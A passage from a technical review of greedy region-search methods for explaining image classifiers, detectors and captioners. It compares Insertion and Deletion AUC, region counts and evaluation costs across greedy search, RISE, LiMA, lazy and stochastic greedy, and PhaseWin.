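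This fits the way *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* uses the search, which stops as soon as the selected regions give the predicted class a probability of 0.7. Whether a real classifier's score is close to submodular on small sets has to be tested. The search provides a partial test without extra runs of the classifier, because it already computes every candidate's gain at every step. If a candidate's gain rises after another region is selected, δ is at least as large as that rise.

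Gu and colleagues explain the success of greedy search without relying on submodularity. Insertion AUC is higher for rankings that raise the response early, and greedy search takes the largest rise at each step. This makes good results plausible but doesn't limit how far they can fall short of the best possible result, since the search that chose two patches of grass also took the largest rise each time. A month later, in their paper on initialization, Gu and colleagues still described greedy ordering as "provably high-quality".

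## Measured accuracy, and how it changes with the number of regions

No theorem guarantees that greedy search ranks regions well for a real classifier, so the evidence for it is experimental. Gu and colleagues ran the broadest test of plain greedy search on superpixels, using three ImageNet classifiers and, for each one, 5,000 photographs that it labels correctly. On all three classifiers, greedy search had better Insertion and Deletion AUC than every non-search method they tested.

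### Greedy search and saliency maps

Gu and colleagues combined the other methods' pixel values within each superpixel and sorted the superpixels by the result, so that every method ranked the same regions. Each cell below gives Insertion AUC first and Deletion AUC second:

| Method | Model evaluations | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ResNet-101 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | not reported | 0.4404 / 0.4783 | 0.3495 / 0.2193 | 0.4649 / 0.3637 |
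| Integrated Gradients | not reported | 0.4213 / 0.5012 | 0.3540 / 0.2271 | 0.5062 / 0.3347 |
| Grad-ECLIP | not reported | 0.6488 / 0.2791 | – | – |
| RISE | 5,000 | 0.6364 / 0.3161 | 0.4627 / 0.1232 | 0.6083 / 0.2429 |
| HSIC-Attribution | 1,536 | 0.6755 / 0.2617 | 0.4405 / 0.1314 | 0.6128 / 0.2233 |
| Greedy search | about 1,740 | 0.8239 / 0.1388 | 0.6525 / 0.0650 | 0.7926 / 0.1449 |

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the photograph. Grad-ECLIP works only on CLIP's transformer models.

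On CLIP ViT-L/14, greedy search scores 0.148 higher than HSIC-Attribution on Insertion AUC and has about half its Deletion AUC. It needed 13% more evaluations than HSIC-Attribution and about a third as many as RISE. However, it needs fewer evaluations than RISE only when the number of regions is small. With 100 regions, it would need 10,100 evaluations, twice as many as RISE.

Some of greedy search's lead is expected, because searching on the two-sided score comes close to optimising the two measures directly. Greedy search does less well on μ-Fidelity, which hides parts of the image and correlates the drop in the class score with the importance the method assigned to them. On CLIP ViT-L/14, Integrated Gradients scores 0.1887, greedy search 0.1743 and HSIC-Attribution 0.1600. The LiMA paper, *Less is More*, cautions that μ-Fidelity may not reflect the quality of an attribution, because a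 network's output need not be a linear combination of its inputs. A ranking also contains no importance values, so these have to be assigned afterwards, and a poor assignment can lower the score of a good ranking.

Scores depend heavily on whether a method ranks superpixels or pixels. The LiMA paper also tests Integrated Gradients on ResNet-101, but hides and reveals the individual pixels that the method's map ranks highest. This gives an Insertion AUC of 0.1482 and a Deletion AUC of 0.0521, compared with 0.5062 and 0.3347 when Gu and colleagues ranked superpixels. The two tests used different samples of photographs and may have masked them differently, but a gap this large probably comes mostly from the switch to superpixels. Removing scattered pixels damages the whole picture, so confidence collapses regardless of where the evidence is, and revealing scattered pixels shows nothing the classifier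 can recognise. A region search therefore has an advantage on Insertion over a pixel-level map even if the search itself adds nothing.

With that caveat, the LiMA paper extends the comparison to nine ImageNet models, including two built on Mamba, a newer alternative to the transformer. SMDL-Attribution, which uses plain greedy search, had a higher Insertion AUC than every non-search method on all nine models. Its lead ranged from 0.014 on ResNet-101 to 0.141 on CLIP ViT-L. Integrated Gradients beat it on Deletion AUC for four of the nine models.

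Greedy search also scores better than RISE on other tasks, though the margin varies. For object detection on MS COCO with Grounding DINO, Gu and colleagues report an Insertion AUC of 0.5195 for greedy search on 50 regions and 0.4412 for RISE. With Florence-2, the Insertion AUCs are close, at 0.7678 and 0.7477, and greedy search improves mainly on Deletion AUC (0.0550 against 0.0972). For captions written by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, greedy search has an Insertion AUC of 0.6405 and RISE 0.5608.

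### Looking for the true class in misclassified birds

An explanation of a mistake can start from either of two classes: the one the classifier chose or the one it should have chosen. In the original *Less is More*, Chen and colleagues took the second route with their 400 misclassified birds. With the HSIC map alone, the peak confidence in the correct species averaged 0.2493. After a greedy search over regions built from the same map it averaged 0.4513, a rise of 81%. Insertion AUC rose from 0.1446 to 0.1772. (The paper calls this an 18.4% gain, but it is 22.5% when measured from the HSIC score, as the other gains are.)

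RISE is missing from that experiment. The LiMA paper adds it for three classifiers and repeats the earlier figures for the other methods:

| Classifier | Method | Peak within the first 25% of the image | Overall peak | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | HSIC-Attribution | 0.1709 | 0.2493 | 0.1446 |
| | RISE | 0.2406 | 0.3807 | 0.2238 |
| | SMDL-Attribution | 0.2430 | 0.4513 | 0.1772 |
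| MobileNetV2 | HSIC-Attribution | 0.1648 | 0.2914 | 0.1635 |
| | RISE | 0.2340 | 0.4280 | 0.2573 |
| | SMDL-Attribution | 0.2460 | 0.5367 | 0.1922 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | HSIC-Attribution | 0.2418 | 0.2679 | 0.1611 |
| | RISE | 0.2958 | 0.3697 | 0.2274 |
| | SMDL-Attribution | 0.2616 | 0.3306 | 0.1748 |

RISE has a higher Insertion AUC than the 2024 search on all three classifiers, and a higher peak on EfficientNetV2-M. The 2024 search was therefore a smaller improvement for misclassified images than its comparison with HSIC-Attribution suggests.

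The problem more likely comes from the regions or the score than from searching itself. LiMA, which searches SLICO superpixels with a variant of greedy search that needs less computation, beats RISE on both measures for all three classifiers. On EfficientNetV2-M, for instance, it reaches a peak of 0.4859 and an Insertion AUC of 0.3518.

### Reading the hidden regions as the cause of the mistake

In their figures, Chen and colleagues darken the regions still hidden at the peak, which they take to be the cause of the error. Suppose a search for the true species gives these confidences (invented):

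| Regions revealed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the true species | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Confidence peaks after three regions, so the last two are the supposed cause of the drop. An experiment supports this reading, since hiding those two regions raises the confidence from 0.15 to 0.60.

But the experiment tests the hidden regions only as a group. If the last two confidences were 0.60 and 0.15, the fourth region would have had no effect, but it might still be hidden if the display stops at the first peak. The individual steps after the peak are more informative because they show which region lowered the confidence. Even then, a region may lower it only in combination with others already shown.

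The LiMA paper counts how often adding one region to the ranking lowers the model's response by more than 0.5, comparing 1,000 photographs that ImageBind classifies correctly with 1,000 that it gets wrong. These drops are more common in the misclassified photographs. A single region that causes such a drop is a much better candidate for the cause of an error than all the regions not yet added when the response peaks.

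The dark area can also be very small. With the HSIC prior, the average peak on the birds was 0.3519 within the first half of the image, 0.3984 within the first three quarters and 0.4513 overall. The last increase means some photographs peaked only after three quarters of the image was visible.

### The wrong class and the true class

Gu and colleagues ran the search for both classes on the same photographs, using 2,000 mistakes for each classifier. RISE was the best of the non-search methods on Insertion AUC and peak confidence in all six cases:

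| Classifier | Class explained | Insertion, RISE | Insertion, greedy | Peak, RISE | Peak, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | wrong | 0.4133 | 0.6837 | 0.7474 | 0.8932 |
| | true | 0.1990 | 0.4827 | 0.4541 | 0.7425 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | wrong | 0.2543 | 0.4831 | 0.5435 | 0.7440 |
| | true | 0.0975 | 0.2747 | 0.2433 | 0.4802 |
| ResNet-101 | wrong | 0.3733 | 0.6671 | 0.6315 | 0.8672 |
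| | true | 0.1456 | 0.4358 | 0.3307 | 0.6606 |

Scores for the true class of a misclassified photograph are lower, but greedy search improves on RISE by a larger factor. Its Insertion AUC is 1.3 to 1.4 times that of RISE on correctly classified photographs. On misclassified photographs, it is 1.7 to 1.9 times that of RISE for the wrong class and 2.4 to 3.0 times for the true class.

Gu and colleagues explain that a weak response makes saliency maps and random masks less reliable. If nearly all of RISE's random masks leave the true class's score close to zero, the averages for different regions hardly differ. Greedy search keeps the regions that provide even a little support and tests the next region together with them.

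The two peaks for CLIP ViT-L/14 add up to 1.64 on average. If either peak is 0.5 or lower in a photograph, their sum is at most 1.5, so both must exceed 0.5 in at least 27% of the photographs. In these, the classifier gives most of the probability to the wrong class when shown one set of regions and to the true class when shown another. Some of these photographs may contain both objects. In others, the search may be finding combinations of regions that happen to raise the probability of either class, so a high peak for the true class doesn't prove that the classifier nearly got the answer right.

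Greedy search has a similar advantage over RISE in explaining the failures of object detectors. When Grounding DINO finds an MS COCO object but gives it the wrong category, greedy search on 100 regions successfully explains 69.7% of the cases, and RISE explains 50.3%. When the detector misses the object, the rates are 41.3% and 26.9%. The LiMA paper also reports an average peak of 0.6915 for LiMA and 0.5171 for RISE on 1,000 lung-tissue images that the medical model QuiltNet misclassified.

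### Are smaller regions more accurate?

In the limitations section of the original *Less is More*, Chen and colleagues write that smaller regions give much better accuracy but take longer to search. They are right about the time, but their experiments are less clear on accuracy, partly because "smaller" can refer to the grid patches or to the regions built from them.

To isolate the size of the regions, one can keep the grid fixed and put more patches into each region. The paper's appendix contains several such pairs, all with an HSIC prior:

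| Images and grid | Regions | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-A, 14 × 14 | 98 → 49 | 0.5703 → 0.5757 | 0.1158 → 0.1133 |
| Celeb-A, 10 × 10 | 50 → 25 | 0.5621 → 0.5645 | 0.1288 → 0.1235 |
| Celeb-A, single pixels | 98 → 49 | 0.5404 → 0.5615 | 0.1258 → 0.1148 |
| CUB, 14 × 14 | 98 → 49 | 0.6343 → 0.6661 | 0.0769 → 0.0652 |
| CUB, 10 × 10 | 50 → 25 | 0.6917 → 0.7262 | 0.0689 → 0.0613 |

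In every row, doubling the size of the regions improves both measures and reduces the computation the search needs. The improvements are small on the faces, but on the birds they are larger than most of the gains the paper reports for its method.

Finer patches help on the Celeb-A faces. With 98 regions, going from a 14 × 14 to a 28 × 28 grid raises Insertion AUC from 0.5703 to 0.5752 and lowers Deletion AUC from 0.1158 to 0.1054, the best Deletion result for that dataset. Chen and colleagues conclude that a finer division suits the faces, as long as the patches are larger than single pixels. They advise against dividing the bird images too finely, because the birds' positions vary greatly and the backgrounds are complex. With about 50 regions, going from a 10 × 10 to a 14 × 14 grid lowers Insertion AUC on the birds from 0.6917 to 0.6661.

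With a prior, the paper's claim holds for patches on the face dataset but not for regions on either dataset. Without a prior, finer plain grids improved Deletion AUC on both datasets but lowered Insertion AUC on the bird dataset.

### Smaller regions and the peak on misclassified birds

The strongest support for smaller regions comes from the misclassified birds. Chen and colleagues tried six plain grids on them:

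| Grid | Subsets scored | Peak within 25% | Peak within 50% | Overall peak | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 325 | 0.2597 | 0.3933 | 0.4514 | 0.1708 |
| 6 × 6 | 666 | 0.2372 | 0.4025 | 0.4720 | 0.1538 |
| 7 × 7 | 1,225 | 0.2430 | 0.4289 | 0.4985 | 0.1621 |
| 8 × 8 | 2,080 | 0.1903 | 0.4005 | 0.5043 | 0.1584 |
| 10 × 10 | 5,050 | 0.2020 | 0.4065 | 0.5237 | 0.1519 |
| 12 × 12 | 10,440 | 0.1667 | 0.3816 | 0.5468 | 0.1247 |

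From the coarsest grid to the finest, the overall peak rises by about a fifth, Insertion AUC falls by about a quarter, and the search scores 32 times as many subsets.

The best grid depends on how much of the image is revealed. The 5 × 5 grid has the highest peak within the first quarter and the 7 × 7 grid within the first half. The 12 × 12 grid peaks higher than both, but only after more than half the image is revealed, so it is a worse choice for finding a small set of regions that supports the true species.

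Part of the rise in the peak also comes from how the peak is measured. It is the highest point on the curve, and a ranking of 144 regions has almost six times as many points as a ranking of 25. Even if both curves followed the same path with the same small fluctuations, the one with more points would tend to have the higher maximum.

Chen and colleagues recommend the 10 × 10 grid when there is no prior, which makes sense if the overall peak matters most. But the 7 × 7 grid reaches 95% of that peak with a quarter as many subsets, and it is better on every other measure in the table.

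### More regions for object detection

On detection, more regions did improve Insertion AUC. Gu and colleagues ran greedy search on Grounding DINO with 50 and then 100 superpixels, on objects that the detector finds correctly:

| Dataset | Insertion, 50 → 100 | Deletion, 50 → 100 | Model evaluations, 50 → 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | 0.5195 → 0.5459 | 0.0375 → 0.0375 | 2,549 → 10,100 |
| RefCOCO | 0.7278 → 0.7419 | 0.1240 → 0.1250 | 2,291 → 10,100 |
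| LVIS, rare classes | 0.3411 → 0.3695 | 0.0265 → 0.0277 | 2,545 → 10,100 |

Doubling the number of regions raises Insertion AUC by 0.014 to 0.028 but requires about four times as many evaluations, and Deletion AUC stays level or gets slightly worse. On MS COCO, replacing RISE with greedy search on 50 regions raises Insertion AUC by 0.078 and halves the number of evaluations. Going from 50 to 100 regions then raises Insertion AUC by only a third as much.

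Detection may benefit from smaller regions because the object being explained can be small. When a photograph is divided into 50 superpixels, each covers about 2% of it, which may be more than a distant cup or bird takes up, so the region also includes background. In CUB-200-2011, each photograph has one bird as its subject, so a region covering 4% of the photograph can still fall well inside the bird. Superpixels may also stay recognisable at sizes where squares don't. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

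### Why small regions are hard to rank

Greedy search depends on its first choices because it never removes a region it has added. It makes those choices with almost the whole image hidden. With a 5 × 5 grid, each first candidate shows 4% of the photograph, which may be enough for a bird's head. With a 12 × 12 grid, each shows 0.7%, and the same head covers about six squares. One square with part of an eye or a few feathers may produce no more response from the model than a square of leaves.

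The other half of a two-sided score, which measures how much the confidence falls when a region is hidden, has the same difficulty. Hiding one of six squares on the head leaves the other five visible, so the confidence may barely drop.

The classifier's score also changes with irrelevant details, such as the edges that the mask creates. Suppose these accidental changes vary between candidates like independent random errors of the same typical size. The largest of 25 such errors is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above zero, and the largest of 144 is about 2.6. Going from 25 to 144 regions therefore cuts the evidence in each region by a factor of almost six, while the largest accidental gain grows by about a third. The search picks the region with the largest gain, so it becomes more likely to start with an irrelevant one.

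This fits the results on the misclassified birds, where the finest grid was worst in the first quarter of the image and best at the end. Chen and colleagues likewise say that dividing an image too finely can make the early search unstable. Deletion AUC should suffer less, because removal starts from a nearly complete photograph, which is closer to the images the classifier was trained on.

Gu and colleagues give three examples that suggest the same thing, although they concern PhaseWin, their faster search. In each, PhaseWin did much worse than greedy search because the superpixels had split the evidence into fragments whose early gains poorly predicted their later value. With fewer, larger regions, the gap nearly closed. However, these photographs had the three largest gaps among 27,000 paired results, so almost any change in how they were divided would probably have narrowed the gaps. The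 examples also show that greedy search can sometimes recover from unstable early gains by scoring every candidate again at each step.

### Choosing the number of regions

With a two-sided score, the 1,536 evaluations that HSIC-Attribution used would be enough to order 38 regions, and the 5,000 that RISE used would be enough for 70. According to the LiMA paper, a plain greedy search on 49 regions with ImageBind took 32 seconds on an NVIDIA 4090 graphics card. If time grows in proportion to the number of evaluations, 100 regions would take a little over two minutes.

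For a photograph of one large object, 25 to 50 regions is a sensible range. The bird results favour the lower end, but they come from grouped patches, not superpixels. Gu and colleagues tested only one superpixel setting on ImageNet, in which they requested 50, so the best number of superpixels for classification is unknown. Using 100 regions is easier to justify for detection, especially with small objects, but even there the extra accuracy is modest.

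For a misclassified photograph, about 50 regions work well for finding a compact part of the image that supports the true class. A finer division makes sense for finding how high the confidence can go, as long as the user treats the resulting peak with some suspicion.

Stopping early works better with large regions. A search that selects only 10 of 100 regions consists entirely of the steps in which small regions are hardest to rank. With the same number of evaluations, a user could rank all the regions of an image divided into 43 larger ones. A user who is still unsure which size to choose could run the search once with 25 regions and once with 50. Together, the two runs take 3,200 evaluations, less than a third of the number needed for 100 regions. If different parts of the image come first in the two rankings, the explanation depends on how the image was divided.

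## Scoring fewer candidates at each step

Greedy search discards most of the scores it computes. With 50 regions, it scores 49 candidates to choose the second, then scores the remaining 48 again to choose the third. If the candidates' ranking hardly changes between steps, most of this rescoring is unnecessary. Several faster searches rely on a stable ranking, and they can choose the wrong region when the ranking changes.

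Here is an invented example of such a change, in which a classifier recognises a bird mainly from its head and tail together:

| Region | Gain when nothing is selected | Gain once the head is selected |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.30 | – |
| Grass | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Branch | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Tail | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Plain greedy search selects the head and then the tail, because it scores the tail again once the head is visible.

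### Lazy greedy

Minoux described the oldest of these shortcuts in *Accelerated Greedy Algorithms for Maximizing Submodular Set Functions* (1978). The search, now known as lazy greedy, scores every region once, selects the best, and then works from the stored gains:

1. Take the region with the highest stored gain and score it again with the current set.
2. If its new gain is at least as high as every other stored gain, select it.
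3. Otherwise, store the new gain and go back to step 1.

If the score is submodular, a region's gain never rises as other regions are selected, so each stored gain is an upper limit on the current one. A region whose recomputed gain exceeds all the other stored gains must therefore be the best candidate. Lazy greedy makes the same selections as plain greedy search, apart from ties, though in the worst case it scores just as many subsets. In the best case it scores one region per step after the initial scan, so a full ordering requires scoring n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1 subsets, which for 50 regions is 99 instead of 1,275.

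Gu and colleagues report in their conference paper on PhaseWin that lazy greedy scores about 0.7nk subsets, with a speed-up of about 1.3. These figures can't apply to a full ordering. With 50 regions and k = 50, 0.7nk is 1,750, more than plain greedy search needs.

When gains can grow, a stored gain is no longer an upper limit on the current gain. In the example, lazy greedy selects the head and then rescores the grass, which has the highest stored gain. The grass's new gain of 0.14 is higher than the stored gains of the branch (0.12) and the tail (0.05), so the search selects the grass. It probably selects the branch next for the same reason. The tail comes last, although it would have added 0.50 at the second step.

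A two-sided score always causes this problem unless it is modular, because a gain that falls during the search has to rise again by the end. Any value that lazy greedy stores at the low point is then too low.

### Stochastic greedy

Mirzasoleiman and colleagues (2015), in *Lazier than Lazy Greedy*, score only a random sample of the remaining regions at each step and select the best region in the sample. To select k of n regions, the sample size is

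(n/k) · ln(1/ε)

where ε is a small number that the user chooses. Over k steps the search scores about n · ln(1/ε) subsets, however large k is. For a monotone submodular function, the selected set reaches on average at least 1 − 1/e − ε of the best possible score.

With ε = 0.1, selecting 10 of 50 regions requires scoring a sample of 12 candidates at each step, or about 120 subsets in total, compared with 455 for plain greedy search. The best region has only a 24% chance of being in the first sample. This matters little for a set of ten, because the search can still pick that region at a later step and end up with the same set.

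In a full ordering, the delay matters. With k = n, the sample size is ln(10) ≈ 2.3, or three regions after rounding up. The best of 50 regions then has a 6% chance of being picked first, and each step of delay lowers Insertion AUC. The LiMA paper, *Less is More*, rejects random sampling for this reason.

Stochastic greedy scores its sampled candidates afresh at each step, so it avoids the errors that lazy greedy makes when gains grow. Growing gains still remove its guarantee, as they do for plain greedy search. In the example, the search also measures how much the tail adds to the head only if the tail is sampled after the head has been selected.

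### LiMA's bidirectional search

LiMA builds the ranking from both ends. It keeps a forward list of the most important regions and a reverse list of the least important ones. Each round works as follows:

1. Score every unranked region together with the forward list.
2. Add the region with the highest score to the forward list.
3. Put the regions with the lowest scores, eight by default, into a pool.
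4. Score each region in the pool together with the reverse list. Move the one with the lowest score to the front of the reverse list.

When eight or fewer regions are left after a forward selection, the search ranks them with ordinary greedy steps. The final ranking is the forward list followed by the reverse list.

Step 4 makes particular sense when the score weights its two sides equally. F(S) and F(V∖S) then always add up to the same number, so the region that gives the reverse list the lowest score also gives the set of all regions ranked ahead of it the highest score. LiMA weights the two sides differently, so this is only roughly true of its score.

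With 49 regions, the scans in step 1 score 49 subsets, then 47, then 45 and so on, because each round ranks two regions. Over twenty rounds, the scans score 600 subsets and the pools add 20 × 8 = 160. The last nine regions take another 45, for a total of 805, compared with 1,225 for plain greedy search. *Less is More* reports 1,660 model evaluations instead of 2,500, about a third fewer. Both figures include 50 evaluations beyond two per subset, presumably for the features of individual regions.

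The saving can't be much more than half, because the scans still cover every unranked region. Doubling the number of regions therefore nearly quadruples the work. For a spectrogram cut into 100 patches, the search needs about 5,960 evaluations.

The paper varied the size of the pool on ImageBind with ImageNet photographs. The count of subsets below follows from the pseudocode:

| Search | Subsets scored | Time | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
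|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain greedy | 1,225 | 32 s | 0.8099 | 0.1260 |
| Pool of 1 | 649 | 16 s | 0.6445 | 0.2048 |
| Pool of 4 | 719 | 18 s | 0.7303 | 0.1309 |
| Pool of 8 | 805 | 20 s | 0.7463 | 0.1280 |
| Pool of 12 | 883 | 22 s | 0.7517 | 0.1271 |
| Pool of 16 | 953 | 25 s | 0.7542 | 0.1269 |

The default setting is 1.6 times faster than plain greedy search but lowers Insertion AUC by 0.064, while Deletion AUC hardly changes. Doubling the pool from 8 to 16 recovers only 0.008 of that loss. The Insertion AUC of 0.7463 that LiMA reports for ImageBind in its main comparison is therefore lower than the same scoring function can reach with a full search.

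The loss probably comes from placing regions at the bottom too early. In the first round, LiMA compares regions when nothing else is visible. In the bird example, a pool of one would contain only the tail, and the search would rank it last in the same round that it ranks the head first. A larger pool offers more choice, but every region in it had a low gain in the same scan. LiMA never moves a region out of the reverse list later.

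The times depend on more than the search. The paper's main comparison gives 39.5 seconds for the same model with the same 49 regions and pool of eight, almost twice the 20 seconds in the table. On other models, the search took from about 5 seconds (ResNet-101) to 199 seconds (LanguageBind) per photograph. RISE was faster on all of them because it used only 500 masks.

### How PhaseWin works

PhaseWin alternates between full scans and cheaper local comparisons. Gu and colleagues describe each phase in the June 2026 version as follows:

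1. **Global scan.** Score every region in the pool with the current set, and store the gains.
2. **Anchor.** Select the region with the highest gain. Its gain becomes the reference for the phase.
3. **Thresholds.** Multiply the reference by a selection ratio and by a much smaller deletion ratio. Regions above the upper threshold are candidates for this phase, those between the thresholds wait for the next scan, and those below the lower one drop out.
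4. **Window.** Sort the candidates by stored gain and put the top ones, 16 for an image with 50 regions, into a window. Score one or more of them again.
5. **Early exit.** If a candidate's new gain is too small a fraction of the reference, end the phase and start again with a full scan.
6. **Deferral.** Otherwise, either select the candidate or postpone it so that others get a turn. A selected candidate's gain becomes the new reference, and the next one in line enters the window.

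Suppose the scan gives six regions gains of 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.004 (invented figures). With a selection ratio of 0.7 and a deletion ratio of 0.025, the thresholds are 0.28 and 0.01. PhaseWin selects the first region as the anchor, puts the next two in the window, keeps the fourth and fifth for later and drops the sixth. If the second region still adds 0.33, PhaseWin selects it. If the exit fraction is one half and the third region now adds only 0.08, the phase ends because 0.08 is less than half of 0.33. PhaseWin has scored eight subsets to select two regions, compared with eleven for plain greedy search.

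PhaseWin saves the most scoring when a phase selects many regions. If every phase selected only its anchor, PhaseWin would be plain greedy search and save none.

PhaseWin does better than lazy greedy on the bird example. The head is the anchor, and no other region reaches the selection threshold of 0.21, so the next full scan finds the tail. If the grass and branch had each scored 0.25 alone, they would have entered the window, and PhaseWin could have selected both before it scored the tail again.

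There are four rules for choosing which regions in the window to rescore. The simplest runs a greedy search inside the window. Another rescores all candidates whose stored gain is above a fraction of the highest stored gain in the window. A third compares the top two candidates. The fourth works through the window in small batches and stops when the remaining stored gains are too low to compete.

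In the supplement to the conference paper, Gu and colleagues describe a more elaborate procedure. They scan all remaining regions a second time after choosing the anchor, add a random sample of weak regions to the candidates, and make the early exit partly random. After a fixed number of phases, the search stops using the window and goes through the candidates in order. They average results over five random seeds and report variance below 2%.

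The rules printed in the 2026 version don't specify where a dropped region goes in a full ordering, although Insertion and Deletion AUC need a place for every region. Gu and colleagues say deletion is rare because the deletion ratio is very small, but if every remaining region would lower the score, all of them except the anchor are dropped at once. For example, if the anchor's gain is −0.10, the thresholds are −0.07 and −0.0025. No other region has a gain above −0.10, so they all fall below both thresholds. The pseudocode therefore doesn't determine how PhaseWin ranks the regions that hurt a prediction.

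### The bound on the number of evaluations

The argument for linear growth again assumes that the regions form blocks of evidence, here q of them, and that the first region from a block supplies nearly all its value. The bound then takes three steps:

1. A region from an untouched block always has a larger gain than one from a block already represented. The anchor of each phase therefore comes from an untouched block, as long as the pool still contains one.
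2. There are q blocks, so at most q phases can start a new one. One last phase deals with the remaining regions, which makes q + 1 phases.
3. A phase scans at most n regions. At most n regions then pass through the window, and each accounts for at most f further scorings, where f is the number of re-evaluations per window scan.

The total is at most of order

(q + 1) · n · (f + 1)

If q and f stay fixed while n grows, this is linear in n.

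The bound describes how the number of subsets scored grows with the number of regions, and it predicts no saving at the sizes used in practice. Gu and colleagues set f to the window size ω for the greedy rule and to log ω for the rule with a cut-off. With a window of 16, five blocks and f = log₂ 16 = 4, the formula gives 6 × 50 × 5 = 1,500 subsets for 50 regions, more than the 1,275 of plain greedy search. It gives fewer than plain greedy search only from 60 regions upwards, or from 204 with the greedy rule's f = 16. The value log ω is also optimistic, because all 16 regions in the window pass the cut-off if their gains are similar.

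Step 2 is also weak. Most regions may still be unranked once every block is represented, yet the proof allows only one scan for all of them. If an early exit ends that last phase, the search needs more scans, unless it appends the remaining regions without scoring them again. The conference paper's more cautious estimate adds a term for the number of early exits, so it is linear only if that number doesn't grow with n.

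With the two-sided score used in the experiments, each block can hold only one region, so q = n and the bound is quadratic.

### Results on image classifiers

Whether PhaseWin saves evaluations in practice is a separate matter from the bound. Gu and colleagues compared it with greedy search on three ImageNet classifiers and three kinds of target. The table averages the three classifiers:

| Class explained | Insertion, greedy | Insertion, PhaseWin | Share kept | Evaluations, greedy | Evaluations, PhaseWin |
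|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 0.756 | 0.721 | 95.4% | 1,739 | 910 |
| Wrong class that the model chose | 0.611 | 0.567 | 92.7% | 1,747 | 1,009 |
| True class that it missed | 0.398 | 0.345 | 86.8% | 1,747 | 946 |

Over all nine settings, PhaseWin keeps 92.5% of greedy search's Insertion AUC and uses 1.83 times fewer evaluations. It keeps the smallest share when the model gives the target class little support. For the true class on CLIP ResNet-101, its Insertion AUC is 0.2193, about 80% of greedy search's 0.2747.

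Even so, PhaseWin is a large improvement on the sampling methods. On photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14 classifies correctly, it reaches an Insertion AUC of 0.7990, compared with 0.6755 for HSIC-Attribution. Unlike plain greedy search, it also needs fewer evaluations than HSIC-Attribution (872 against 1,536).

The gap to greedy search varies a lot between images. Across 27,000 pairs of results, greedy search led by an average of 4.1 points, where a point is 0.01 of Insertion AUC. It led by more than ten points on 13.1% of the images, and these images account for 53.7% of its total lead on the images where it was ahead. The share of images with a lead this large was 20.1% on CLIP ResNet-101 and 7.7% on the ordinary ResNet-101.

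Gu and colleagues conclude that PhaseWin is close to greedy search on ordinary images, and that the gap is within two points when the extreme cases are excluded. But excluding the images where greedy search wins by the most would narrow its lead over any method. Someone explaining a single photograph also can't tell whether it is one of the 13% without running greedy search. PhaseWin is therefore a safer choice for averages over many images than for one important case.

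### Results on detectors and captions

The savings are larger for the object detector Grounding DINO. Each cell below gives the result for greedy search and then for PhaseWin on objects that the detector finds correctly:

| Dataset and regions | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | Evaluations | Insertion kept | Evaluations used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO, 50 | 0.5195 → 0.4785 | 0.0375 → 0.0424 | 2,549 → 537 | 92% | 21% |
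| RefCOCO, 50 | 0.7278 → 0.7013 | 0.1240 → 0.1473 | 2,291 → 630 | 96% | 28% |
| LVIS rare classes, 50 | 0.3411 → 0.3071 | 0.0265 → 0.0303 | 2,545 → 466 | 90% | 18% |
| MS COCO, 100 | 0.5459 → 0.5141 | 0.0375 → 0.0410 | 10,100 → 2,853 | 94% | 28% |
| RefCOCO, 100 | 0.7419 → 0.7377 | 0.1250 → 0.1529 | 10,100 → 3,383 | 99% | 33% |
| LVIS rare classes, 100 | 0.3695 → 0.3363 | 0.0277 → 0.0309 | 10,100 → 2,727 | 91% | 27% |

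The conference paper's abstract claims to keep over 95% of greedy search's faithfulness with 20% of its evaluations. None of these six rows meets both figures for Insertion AUC. The two that keep at least 95% of greedy search's score use 28% and 33% of its evaluations.

PhaseWin's results are closest to those of greedy search on MS COCO objects that Grounding DINO misses. With 100 regions, PhaseWin slightly beats greedy search on these objects, with an Insertion AUC of 0.2156 against 0.2102, and uses 21% of the evaluations. It also explains 44.4% of these cases, against 41.3%. Gu and colleagues suggest that deferral sometimes helps the search avoid a poor early choice. This is possible because greedy search doesn't always find the best order. For MS COCO objects that the detector puts in the wrong category, greedy search is ahead again, explaining 69.7% of cases against 63.8%.

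PhaseWin saves much less on Florence-2. With 50 regions, it avoids 14% of the evaluations on MS COCO and 8% on RefCOCO. Accuracy barely changes, with an Insertion AUC of 0.7615 against 0.7678 for greedy search on MS COCO, and 0.8312 against 0.8301 on RefCOCO. Gu and colleagues attribute the small savings to Florence-2's weaker local submodularity. Most phases probably selected hardly more than their anchor, which would explain both the small savings and the similarity to greedy search's results.

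Results for captions fall in between. With 64 requested regions, PhaseWin used 3.0 times fewer evaluations than greedy search on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL model and kept 99% of greedy search's Insertion AUC. On the larger model, it used 2.1 times fewer evaluations and kept 98%.

### The speed-up of 29 times

Gu and colleagues report speed-ups of 3.2 to 29 times on Grounding DINO. The upper figure comes from LVIS objects that the detector misses, where greedy search needs 10,100 evaluations and PhaseWin needs 348.4. But greedy search ranked 100 regions there, while PhaseWin ranked only 50.

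Greedy search on 50 regions would need at most 2,550 evaluations, so switching from 100 regions to 50 accounts for a factor of about four. PhaseWin accounts for the remaining factor of about seven. It also does much worse than greedy search in this comparison. Its Insertion AUC is 0.0787, compared with 0.1155, and it explains 17.0% of the cases, compared with 30.2% for greedy search and 18.7% for RISE.

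When both methods use 100 regions, PhaseWin uses 1,509 evaluations on the same objects, 6.7 times fewer. Across all the Grounding DINO results that compare equal numbers of regions, the ratio ranges from 3.0 to 6.7.

### Does the count grow linearly?

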